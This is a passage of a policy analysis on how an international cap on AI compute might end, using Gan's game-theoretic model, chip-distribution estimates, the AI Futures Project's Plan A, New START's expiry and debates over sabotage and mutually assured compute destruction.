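| No pause | 18.0 | 24.0 | 6.0 |
| After 12 months | 11.2 | 15.9 | 4.6 |
| After 24 months | 6.5 | 9.7 | 3.2 |
| After 36 months | 3.6 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| After 60 months, as Finke recommends | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

A always arrives first, but a three-year pause cuts its lead from six months to less than two. The shorter lead may be worth as much as the longer one, since AI advances further in each month. But it leaves A less time for safety checks, and A loses first place at the top if it restarts much more than two months late. The last row assumes that the number of chips grows about a thousandfold in five years, which is probably far more than anyone could build.

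In the main calibration, A's lead grows instead, because B relies mostly on copying, which does not speed up as chips accumulate. At the start of the pause, B could advance at about 62% of A's speed. When both restart at month 36, that falls to about 18%. The calibration may underestimate B's speed, because better AI would probably help B copy faster too.

A cap on training runs alone does not freeze the stock of chips or stop research into better methods. An agreement that also did both would come closest to restoring the position at signing.

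### Cheating shortly before the end

A fixed end date limits what a late cheater can gain. If B starts cheating after month 31.8 of the 36-month pause, it has too little time left to catch up, so A still leads when the pause ends, even if inspectors find nothing.

That is why Gan's low-cost case, where monitoring costs half as much as in the main example, ends at month 31.8. After that, Gan's game no longer describes the choice B faces.

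Under the same calibration, if B starts cheating at month 33 and can use all its chips in secret, it still closes about three-quarters of the gap with A before A restarts.

At the monitoring cost in the main example, the pause is dangerous between months 18.9 and 31.8. During that period, the countries will no longer pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating, and B still has time to overtake A before the restart. Ending the pause by about month 25.8 would remove this danger, because A would restart before B could overtake it, whenever B began cheating after month 18.9.

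That date is inferred from Gan's results and depends on his invented payoffs. Ending early would also be somewhat less safe. In Gan's model, the chance of a catastrophe is about 7% with a 24-month mutual pause and 2.3% with a 36-month one. These figures assume that the first country to reach the top of the scale also ends the danger from the other country's AI.

### Using the cap to level the ranking

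The AI Futures Project explains in its *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* how Plan A would help other companies to catch up with the leaders.

Companies would do frontier research in monitored data centres, and almost all of their algorithms, code and documentation would become public immediately. Anyone could rent computing power there and experiment on unfinished models. The finished models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, would stay inside the data centres, along with much of the training data. To make weights harder to steal, the plan would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte per second.

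Followers could therefore read the leader's methods while the ceiling on capability held the leader in place. Gan's formula suggests that the follower in the main calibration would draw level in about 12 months, or sooner if publication sped up copying, because a leader stuck at a fixed ceiling is in the same position as one that has halted. Plan A allows several years for this. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo expects that by 2036 or 2037, companies in several countries would have reached the level at which the plan pauses development.

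Even full publication would leave some advances private. The *Transparency Plan* estimates that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full publication, compared with 47% if auditors released only filtered reports and 14% if researchers had to stay inside a secure site. It describes these figures as very rough guesses by people who are not security experts. Large improvements to training data are among the advances most likely to stay private. Companies would also need chips to use what they had read, and in the scenario the United States starts with a significant advantage in computing power.

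Both governments would also have to agree on when to raise the ceiling. A country whose companies had reached it would want to raise it soon, while one whose companies were still catching up would have a reason to wait. The review *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling such disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that learns on the job. Chinese regulators want to allow it and American regulators want to ban it, so the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree on a ban. The reviewer argues that governments sign agreements to avoid settling disputes this way. A member of the AI Futures Project replies that handling disputes case by case would improve on the present situation, and welcomes proposals for a better procedure.

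Successful levelling would make readiness even more important when the ceiling finally went, because A would have no lead left to absorb a delay.

### Whether a leader would accept a tie

Astral Codex Ten describes Plan A's arrangement as an "enforced tie" that would favour China because China is currently behind. By the same logic, the United States would give up an advantage. The *Transparency Plan* expects large parts of the US executive branch and the leading AI companies to oppose full publication, though a company with many chips but weaker methods might gain from it.

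The leader might still sign if it thought a race was dangerous enough. Gan's game assumes that an agreement preserves each country's share of control over AI, but its payoffs can also illustrate a tie. A country values survival at 1 and full control at 4, while racing lowers its payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Suppose a mutual pause carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and the leader expects 80% of control if it survives a race.

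| Leader's estimate of the risk of catastrophe in a race | Value of racing | Value of an agreement that preserves its 80% share | Value of an agreement that cuts its share to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, as in Gan's example | 1.72 | 3.58 | 2.50 |
| 15% | 2.77 | 3.58 | 2.50 |

A leader that puts the risk of racing at 40% gains from either agreement, whether it freezes the ranking or levels it. If it puts the risk at 15%, it gains from a freeze but would rather race than accept a tie. Monitoring costs would make both agreements less attractive. The payoffs are only illustrative, but they show why the objection to levelling is strongest when the leader believes it can win safely.

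Such a leader could propose a freeze followed by a planned restart, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S. In the team's preferred version, states stop making frontier AI more capable, spend several years planning, and then resume. But the team thinks that even a well-run Plan S would plausibly collapse into another dangerous race within a decade or so, according to passages quoted in *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. If so, the freeze that is easier for a leader to sign may also be less likely to last until its planned end.

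### When renewal talks fail

A cap can also expire because governments fail to agree on a replacement. In that case, they know the expiry date but may not know until the last day whether the limits will continue. The nuclear arms treaty New START ended this way on 5 February 2026. Nuclear arsenals are a poor guide to who would lead in AI, but the treaty's last years are useful evidence of how governments respond to a deadline.

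New START had a ten-year term and allowed a single five-year extension, which the United States and Russia agreed to in 2021 (Breaking Defense, 2026), so both knew its final date five years ahead. Russia promised to keep to the weapons limits even when it suspended its participation in 2023, and the United States also continued to observe them while taking some countermeasures.

In September 2025, Russia offered to observe the main limits for another year without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but apparently did not answer before the deadline, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Hours after the treaty expired, he called for a new one instead of an extension of the old limits (DW, 2026). He also wanted China to join, which Beijing had refused (Associated Press, 2026).

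Restraint did not end immediately after the expiry. Wolf (2026) reported on 11 February that Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. But negotiations on a replacement had still not begun by late September, when a Kremlin spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026).

Similar uncertainty could cause A to lose its lead. Suppose B has privately decided to refuse a renewal and prepares to restart, while A expects an extension. The vote fails on the last day of the 36-month pause, and A begins its four-month restart only then. In the main calibration, B overtakes A about two weeks before A is ready. B has broken no rule, but it gains as much as it would by withdrawing without notice.

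Finke's design carries this risk, since the cap continues after five years only if the members agree to extend it. They could reduce the risk by voting on an extension at least 12 months before the cap expires. If the vote failed, even a country that needed a new gigawatt data centre might have time to build one.

Governments would also need to negotiate any replacement before the old cap ended. The Kremlin spokesman expected talks on a new nuclear treaty to take a long time. In Gan's main calibration, A would reach the top of the scale only 3.6 months after the restart, so talks that began after the expiry would probably finish too late.

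## The case that chips, staff and existing models matter more than how the cap ends

The way a compute cap ends can give one country a head start of weeks or months, but the race that follows may last longer. On a rival view, the ending therefore matters little, because the developer with the most usable chips, the best researchers and the strongest unreleased models soon pulls ahead. A competitor's early start only delays this, whether the cap collapses after a discovery, a withdrawal, years of erosion or a failed vote.

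The view is convincing when one side has far more chips than the other and the decisive level of AI is still a year or more away. It is much less convincing when the rival is stronger or that level of AI is near.

### Where the chips are

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. The gap is widening. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the United States took 78% of new computing power in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but they are weaker on average, partly because of American export controls.

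China can't easily close this gap with its own factories. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it has no access to foreign memory chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get at home, its output in 2028 would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

Smuggled processors help more. Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled stock implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025. The true figure could be higher. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says its data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. At the efficiency of OpenAI's fleet, that would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. This is near the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggling, although the two estimates may cover different periods.

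Even so, all of China had only slightly more computing power than the largest American developer was using. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | Computing power in use, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
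| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

These numbers are already out of date. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, as much as China's entire stock nine months earlier.

The five developers together used about 6 million H100-equivalents, less than a third of the world's total, and they didn't own all of them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

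Owning chips could matter a great deal in the first months after a cap ends. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, roughly three times what its own laboratory was using. It could give Google DeepMind more of them as cloud contracts ran out or as it cut back other services. Anthropic would have to negotiate for more, and Google is one of its main suppliers. So a developer might lead when the cap ended and then fall behind because a competitor supplied its chips.

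### Moving chips from customers back to research

During a cap on training, developers can use these chips to serve paying customers, then move them back to research once the cap ends.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the size of the shift with two hypothetical company disclosures. Without a pacing rule, the company uses 66% of its computing power to make models more capable and 19% to serve customers. The rest goes to safeguards, other research and idle machines. Under a pacing rule, the share for capability research falls to 20% and the share serving customers rises to 51%.

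To reverse the change, the company would limit its customers' access or raise prices, then give the freed chips to its researchers. Capability research would have 3.3 times as much computing power. In Gan's model, where quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research, that research would go about 1.8 times as fast. Getting the same increase in computing power by buying chips would take about ten months, even if the company's stock doubled every six months.

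Under a stricter rule, developers would have more research speed to regain when it ends. One option in the AI Futures Project's pacing proposals reserves at least 70% of a company's computing power for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that the company must publish, leaving at most 5% for capability research. Going from 5% back to 66% would multiply research speed by about 3.6, equivalent to about 22 months of chip purchases.

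Chips that serve customers aren't perfect substitutes for research chips. An H100-equivalent measures peak arithmetic speed, but memory and the connections between chips matter too. By another measure from Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so a fleet can improve much faster at one task than at another. A large training run also needs many well-connected chips, so a fleet spread over small sites near customers may not suit it.

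But most research doesn't consist of giant training runs. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work rather than the final training of models. Dean and Larsen also count generating data and running coding agents as capability research when they help build better models. A company could do much of this from the first day on ordinary chips used to serve customers.

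The main cost is commercial. A company that went from the paced example back to the unpaced one would take away more than half of the computing power its customers had been using, and might break contracts or lose those customers to a slower competitor. A government that thought the race was urgent could make the shift much faster by ordering it and paying for it.

American developers would have more chips to switch from serving customers to training when the cap ends, because they have more customers. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. During a long cap, that revenue would also help American companies keep buying chips.

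### What a better model or a better team is worth

Chips are easier to count than researchers, and Gan's model leaves researchers out, but they surely matter in practice. Researchers decide which experiments to run and remember what failed before, so a company that keeps its team through the cap can restart large projects sooner.

The value of a large team should fall as AI takes over more of the work. Gan's scale starts at the point where AI can automate machine learning engineering, so a company at that point could replace some missing engineers with copies of its model, if it had the chips to run them.

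Under Gan's assumptions, research at the top of the scale goes ten times as fast as research at the bottom with the same chips. Halfway up, it goes about 3.2 times as fast, and a developer still at the bottom would need ten times as many chips to match that speed. The chip figure is inferred from the model, and nobody has measured how many extra chips would make up for a lower position on the scale.

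An unreleased model can therefore be a large hidden asset. For this reason, the simplest pause in the AI Futures Project's proposals also covers models that companies use only internally. Another proposal would let companies do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. When such a rule ended, each company could start using its newest model for research. If the permitted model were at the bottom of Gan's scale and the newest were nine months of full-speed progress ahead of it, research would become 50% faster, as if the company had 2.3 times as many chips.

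Available rankings mostly compare released models, so they could mislead a government that wants to know who would lead after the cap. A company might keep its best model private because serving it is too expensive, or because the cap forbids its release.

### A leader that misses the whole violation

In Gan's main calibration, A reaches the top of the scale first, at month 39.6, even if B cheats with all its chips throughout the 36-month pause and A never notices.

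Gan's equations imply that B gains little from its two-year lead. By month 36, B has climbed only about a fifth of the scale, which a full-speed developer would have done in its first ten months. A then restarts with the chips it added during the pause and passes B before month 38. If B copied nothing more, it would reach the top at about month 48.

A's recovery would be slower if chips accumulated more slowly than the fourfold a year that Gan assumes. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the world's stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the full-speed climb still took 18 months, A would reach the top about four months after its restart at the first rate, or about six at the second,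 instead of 3.6, and would still beat B comfortably.

This is the best quantitative support for the view that resources matter more than how the cap ends. Discovered cheating should hurt A more than any other ending, yet A wins here without discovering anything. But the result depends heavily on B being weak. The next table gives B more computing power, using the stronger followers from Gan's paper. A reaches the top at month 39.6 in every row. The dates for B are inferred from Gan's equations.

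| B's own research relative to A's | Share of A's computing power that would give this speed | Month in which B reaches the top |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (main calibration) | 1.7% | about 48 |
| 0.27 | 7% | 37 |
| 0.42 | 18% | 31 |
| 0.71 | 50% | 24 |
| 1.00 | 100% | 20 |

A wins only in the first row. The result changes once B's research runs at about 23% of A's pace, which requires roughly a twentieth of A's computing power. China's share of computing power is 10% and America's is 72%, so China has about 14% as much as America, enough to do research at 37% of the American pace in this model. A follower of that strength would reach the top around month 33, three months before A restarted, even if it copied nothing.

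It could do so only by using all its chips in secret for almost three years. If inspectors kept about two-thirds of them out of its reach, A would win again. Plan A expects a covert project to have far less than the remaining third. Good control of chips therefore supports the rival view, because it gives the lawful developers a large advantage over the covert project.

How far away the decisive level of AI is matters as much as B's strength. If that level were less than about 11 months of full-speed progress beyond the point where A stopped, even the weak B of the main calibration would reach it first. If it were nine months of such progress away, B would reach it around month 34, while A was still paused, so A's additional chips would not help it win the race.

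### Whether a head start compounds

The main objection to this view is that an early lead may grow, because a better model speeds up the research that produces the next one. If so, a few months of secret work could matter more than a large stock of chips.

Gan's model already includes this feedback, and A still recovers in the main calibration. A gets the same acceleration when it reaches the same level of capability, and has more chips at each stage. Making the feedback stronger for both countries wouldn't change who won if the full climb still took 18 months and B's relative strength stayed the same. A head start becomes a permanent lead only when the other side has too few chips to offset it.

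Two countries with equal models and equal chips are in that position. For them, Gan calculates how long a cheater needs to build a decisive lead, meaning the progress a full-speed developer makes in its first Δ (delta) months. If the cheating starts d months into the pause, the answer is

time needed = ln(1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1) × e^(−γd)) / γ

Research capacity doubles every 12 months, and γ (gamma) is its monthly growth rate. With Δ = 12 and d = 24, the expression in the outer brackets equals 1 + 1 × ¼, so the cheater needs 3.86 months. The distance is the same as at the start of the pause, but the cheater has four times the research capacity.

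One way to judge which value of Δ is right is to compare how each lead would affect the speed of research. The second and third columns below are for a cheater that starts at the bottom of the scale, and are inferred from Gan's assumption about better models. The time columns come from his paper and assume that the cheater can use all its chips.

| Lead assumed to be decisive (months of full-speed progress) | Gain in the cheater's research speed | Chips the victim would need to match it | Months needed if cheating starts on the first day | At month 12 | At month 24 |
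|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.3 times | 1.6 times as many | 6.0 | 3.26 | 1.71 |
| 9 | 1.5 times | 2.3 times as many | 9.0 | 5.08 | 2.72 |
| 12 | 2.0 times | 3.9 times as many | 12.0 | 7.02 | 3.86 |
| 18 | 10 times | 100 times as many | 18.0 | 11.24 | 6.52 |

A head start that can decide a race between developers with equal numbers of chips can make little difference when one has far more. A victim with as many chips as the cheater couldn't match its speed after any of these leads, but a victim with five times as many could still do so after a 12-month lead. The United States now has about seven times as many chips as China, so a Chinese developer would need a lead of roughly 14 months of full-speed progress to do research as fast as its American rival.

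A lead may be decisive for reasons outside this model. B might use better AI to break into A's data centres or sabotage its chip supply before A's larger fleet could make a difference. The rival view holds only if A can keep its chips running while it is behind.

### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

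That is good evidence that chips matter, at least at one company and up to that date. If a small advantage in models were already compounding, the index should have started to curve upward.

The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements may be right, since AI could contribute a lot to each new model while other sources of progress became harder to find, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Something may also have changed since the October report. Outsiders can't tell from an interview, but the October report at least describes a measured trend.

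The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately and substantially slow down. Before the update, even the author who expected such AI soonest gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The authors now put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

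This evidence conflicts with Google DeepMind's October report less than it seems, because laboratories may differ and a forecast is about the future. It is still weak evidence that a head start would compound today. But for a cap that hasn't been negotiated yet, the forecast may matter more than current conditions. Plan A's deal comes in 2029. If the November forecasts are right, a cap that began then would freeze developers at or beyond the level where AI does most of the research, perhaps with only a few months of full-speed progress left. In that case, an early start would be worth much more than it is now.

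### How the depth of the cap changes the answer

The rival view is strongest for a cap that limits only training runs. Companies keep buying chips under such a cap, and by the time it ends, those with the most chips can outpace almost any hidden project. Plan A works similarly, and the levelling that the AI Futures Project wants would make companies' models more alike, so differences in chips would matter more.

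Members of the Plan A team say that a covert project with about 100,000 chips would bring little strategic advantage in such a world. If the chips were H100s, the project would have a thousandth of the research computing power that the plan assumes for 2029 and, by Gan's rule, would progress at about 3% of the pace of lawful research.

The same 100,000 chips might matter a lot if states had dismantled the chip industry by destroying most existing AI chips and the factories and machines that make new ones. The team imagines a covert project that has worked through the 2030s while talks about a safe restart dragged on. By 2040 its methods are 10 to 100 times as efficient as those of 2030, and it is only a few years from fully automating AI research. With a 100-fold gain, its 100,000 chips would do the work of 10 million chips using 2030 methods. That is more chips than the five leading American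 developers were using at the end of 2025. The team doesn't think the outcome of such a contest is obvious.

A cap this deep would remove the advantage that the rival view relies on, because no lawful developer would have a large fleet of chips to move back to research. Each would have to wait for new factories. The violator could use its lead for years, so it would matter a great deal whether the others discovered its project before or after the cap ended. Staff would also matter more, since only people who still knew how to build chips and train large models could shorten the wait.

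A stock of that size is hard to conceal today. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, uses 170 megawatts for its computing equipment and cost $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Researchers estimated its capacity partly from satellite images. Newer Nvidia chips need less electricity for the same work. At the average efficiency of OpenAI's fleet, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 110 megawatts, which a violator could divide among several sites. Under a deep cap, a modest number of smuggled Nvidia chips could therefore be a greater threat than a larger number of Chinese ones.

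The draft by Scher and colleagues lies between these extremes. It keeps large data centres running under inspection, so lawful fleets would still exist when the cap ended. But its strict limit on training would make even a small hidden fleet powerful. If a hidden fleet were discovered, the lawful developers could recover quickly, provided they were allowed to use their chips at once and the violator hadn't already reached the decisive level.

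### Measurements that would narrow the dispute

Several numbers behind this disagreement could be measured before any cap began. To test Gan's assumption that quadrupling computing power doubles research speed, developers could compare similar teams with different amounts of computing power. If speed rose in proportion to computing power instead, a sevenfold advantage in chips would make research seven times as fast rather than 2.7 times, and an early start would be worth much less.

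Auditors could also time a drill in which a company moved a tenth of the chips that serve its customers to research and back. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies might publish reports every two weeks on how they use their computing power. These would show how fast a real shift happened and how much of the new capacity produced useful research. The developer with the most chips would benefit if the shift took days, but a secret violator would have plenty of time if it took six months.

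Finding out whether a lead compounds would require several laboratories to publish the kind of index Google DeepMind described, along with how much computing power they spend on research. If progress kept accelerating while that computing power stayed constant, that would be strong evidence for the objection. Outside testers would also need access to unreleased models, as the AI Futures Project proposes, because comparing only public models could miss the most important lead.

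The follower's reliance on copying is harder to isolate, but changes in access offer a natural test. If Chinese progress slowed sharply after American companies blocked distillation, B would look more like the weak follower that A can beat after a three-year sleep. If progress barely slowed, B would belong further down the table, with the followers that reach the top before A.

The time left to reach decisive AI will probably remain the most uncertain number. Gan cites published forecasts of the time from automated engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, and their medians range from 9 to 18 months. The weak follower beats a leader that did nothing during the whole pause if that step takes 9 months, but loses if it takes 18.

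## Whether compliant states would act on a warning

A government that learns of a violation still has to decide how to respond, and it may have very little time. In Gan's main calibration, A had about 18 days to spare when B cheated from month 12 and inspectors took six months to find out. If A's leaders had taken a month to decide, B would have overtaken A before A could restart.

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, studied this problem when the main arms-control proposal was a ban on nuclear tests. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters a state from cheating only if the state fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He added in his 1961 essay "After Detection—What?" that a violator may be able to discourage, circumvent or absorb the other side's reaction.

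According to *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001), Iklé doubted that most of the available penalties would work. He thought people forget violations too quickly for world opinion to do violators much harm. He expected sanctions to worry cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and to be hard to sustain because the injured country often has other policies it values more. He also thought that neither political nor economic sanctions would work without military measures.

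Iklé divided the military measures into two kinds. Restorative measures bring back the situation that would have existed without the treaty. They deter weakly, because a cheater who expects nothing worse can think "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive measures, such as a lasting military build-up, can leave the cheater worse off than if it had complied, but the injured states must pay for the build-up and accept a more dangerous competition.

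Under a compute cap, a compliant state could respond to a violation by waiting, restarting its own development, cutting off the violator's chips, sabotaging its project or destroying its data centres. Restarting would only partly restore the compliant state's position, because the violator would keep whatever progress it made during the pause. The compliant state may restart in first place but with most of its lead gone.

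### Whether a restart is worth the danger

Restarting also turns a one-sided violation into a race, which may be more dangerous for everyone. Gan asks when a government would do it anyway. If it waits, it gives up control over AI to the violator. If it restarts, it recovers a share of that control but pays for development and accepts a higher risk of catastrophe. Restarting makes sense if

chance of surviving the race × share of control × value of control > extra development cost + added risk of catastrophe × value of survival

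In the main example, the left side is 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2 and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. The government therefore restarts, and a potential cheater can foresee this.

That threat makes inspection useful. In the same example, B's payoff is 2.5 if both countries comply, 3.2 if it cheats and A does not respond, and 1.0 if A catches it and restarts. A restart leaves B worse off than complying because a race is dangerous for the cheater too, which partly answers Iklé's objection to restorative measures. But if B knows that A will never restart, it expects 3.2 whether or not inspectors catch it, and better inspection adds no deterrence.

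The condition depends on how dangerous the race is and how well the victim expects to do in it. The next table varies both and keeps Gan's other invented values, including a 20% risk of catastrophe if only the violator advances. The additional cases are calculated from Gan's condition and are not in the paper.

| Risk of catastrophe in a race | Cost of restarting | Benefit if the victim expects 30% of control | If it expects 50% | If it expects 80% |
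|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, as in Gan's example | 0.8 | 0.72 | 1.20 | 1.92 |
| 60% | 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 1.28 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

A compliant state that expects to do well in a race will restart AI development at a level of risk that would make a weaker state wait. The benefit of restarting depends on the share of control a state expects to win, so a late warning can also make a government less willing to respond. A country that discovers the violation after losing its lead may expect only 30% of control and decide that this is too little to justify the risk.

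The problem is worse in Gan's simulation, where the risk of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race from the start of the pause, twice the figure in the main example. At that risk, A would rather keep waiting than answer a violation, so no amount of monitoring can deter B. A's threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months, when safety research done during the pause has lowered the risk enough. At the main example's monitoring cost, the agreement is then workable until month 10.4. After that, so many chips have piled up that A would have too little time to respond.

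The danger that makes governments want a cap can also make them afraid to respond to a violation. Lowering the danger reduces that fear, but it also reduces what they will pay for monitoring. When Gan lowers the risk of full-speed development from 75% to 25%, a race between the two countries carries a 28% risk and the threat to restart is credible from the first day. But because the countries also gain less from the agreement, they will pay for enough monitoring only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

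Gan estimates that if the agreement in the main example required B to do as much safety research as A, it would remain workable until month 25.5 instead of 18.9, because cooperation would be safer. But in the game this requirement ends once somebody cheats, so it doesn't make a restart any less dangerous.

A government that waits could still finish first, as A does in the main calibration, if it has far more chips than its rival and the decisive level of AI is distant. If it misjudges that distance, it might not get another chance to respond.

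### Cutting off chips or sabotaging the project

A state that fears a race could try to slow the violator without speeding up its own research. The mildest way is to stop selling it chips and the machines that make them. This takes a coalition, since the important suppliers are in several countries. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman expects Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and others to bargain for concessions before they join any worldwide AI agreement. They would probably do the same before enforcing one.

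Chip sanctions also work slowly because the violator keeps the chips it already has. In Gan's model, halving the growth of B's research capacity raises its catch-up time at the start of the pause from 12 months to only 13.3. That delay might save a leader that was about to be overtaken, but it wouldn't stop a violator that already had enough chips. Sanctions would also hurt China much more than the United States, which has more chips and closer ties to the suppliers.

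Sanctions can still influence a government that wants something in return. Roberts reports that the American negotiator Robert Gallucci thought they played an important part in moving North Korea's leaders during the nuclear crisis of the 1990s. A state that expects to win decisive power through AI may be harder to persuade.

Sabotage could work faster. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence idea from 2025, holds that rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive attempt to dominate AI alone. They might secretly corrupt its training runs or, in an extreme case, bomb its data centres. Supporters argue that the AI powers already face this threat because such projects are relatively easy to damage. Each state should then hold back because it expects to lose whatever it builds.

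Unlike a restart, sabotage doesn't require a large stock of chips. A follower that would do badly in a race could still damage the leader's data centres, so it might choose sabotage in the cases where the table shows it waiting. If the attack succeeded and nobody retaliated, the violator's progress would stop and the compliant states could remain paused. The violator would keep the methods it had discovered and any surviving copies of its models.

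MAIM seems better suited to stopping a state that races openly than one that cheats in secret, because large, openly declared data centres are easy to locate, while a covert project that inspectors can't find is also hard to sabotage. The saboteur also has to judge when a rival's project has become dangerous enough to attack. Striking too early may start a conflict over an ordinary training run, but waiting too long may give the violator time to copy its best model elsewhere.

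### Plan A's threat to destroy the data centres

In Plan A, AI Futures Project proposes that the world deliberately enter into "mutually assured compute destruction", with the means of destruction built into the agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo describes two methods in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. The United States would also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada, so that each could seize the other's without attacking its home territory. Kokotajlo expects the staff to destroy the chips before the enemy could take them.

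The threat is meant to keep chips that accumulate during the deal from speeding up a resumed race. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. It takes AI Futures Project's estimates to imply that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

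The exact speeds are uncertain. AI Futures Project's best guess is that research speed changes sixfold for each tenfold change in computing power, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. Gan's rule that quadrupling computing power doubles research speed implies a factor of only about 3.2, which would turn the year into about five weeks in 2033 and less than four days in 2040. Even at that rate, a government that spent a week on the decision in 2040 would be too late.

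#### Why a state might not press the button

Forethought doubts that governments could detect a violation and destroy the violator's chips within days, but it worries most that they would choose not to. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects retaliation. Under Plan A, the fear of retaliation would discourage the country that is supposed to punish the violator. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed the American data centres, China would expect to lose its own.

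The economic loss would also grow with time. To stop the violator from rebuilding, the other side would have to destroy its chip factories and AI-run industry as well as its data centres. Forethought thinks this could mean most of the physical economy by then. It also points out that Nvidia has already successfully lobbied the US government to lift export controls on its chips. Companies would fight much harder to prevent the destruction of their whole industry.

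Kokotajlo accepts that the cost would be huge and considers this useful. He told 80,000 Hours that countries should not be able to threaten each other's computing power over a tariff, so destruction has to be a last resort. For lesser disputes, they would use ordinary diplomatic pressure. He also concedes that other countries might be "too chicken" to act. In his example, a new American president approves self-improving AI after some real progress on safety. Other governments have doubts but think things will probably turn out fine, so they leave the data centres alone.

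Kokotajlo argues that this would still be better than today's race, since governments that were frightened enough would have acted. But if destroying the data centres is ruinously expensive, a government might believe that the danger was serious and still leave them alone, because the loss to its own economy would be certain and immediate. The country that took the risk would then lead, and its rivals' restraint would be weak evidence of how large they thought the risk was.

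Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could destroy the data centres automatically on detecting a violation. This would remove the hesitation, but it would also remove the human who might notice a false alarm. Friedman already worries that exposed data centres would tempt states to strike first or seize them in a crisis. Nuclear forces can survive a first strike and hit back, but these data centres would be hostages, and each side might feel it had to use them before losing them.

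#### Who would lead after the destruction

Destroying the chips outside protected storage would largely restore the distribution from before the deal. In Plan A's scenario for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%. Forethought notes that countries would also keep some chips in protected storage, in amounts that match their stocks before the deal. If only those chips survived, the American share would be 80% and the Chinese share 8%.

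China's disadvantage would therefore grow from roughly 1:2 to 1:10. By Gan's rule, its research would slow from about three-quarters of the American pace to just under a third. China would have less reason than the United States to start the destruction, so an American threat to punish Chinese cheating would be more credible than a Chinese threat to punish American cheating. This conclusion is inferred from the shares and assumes that the storage sites survive and that both countries can get their stored chips running equally fast.

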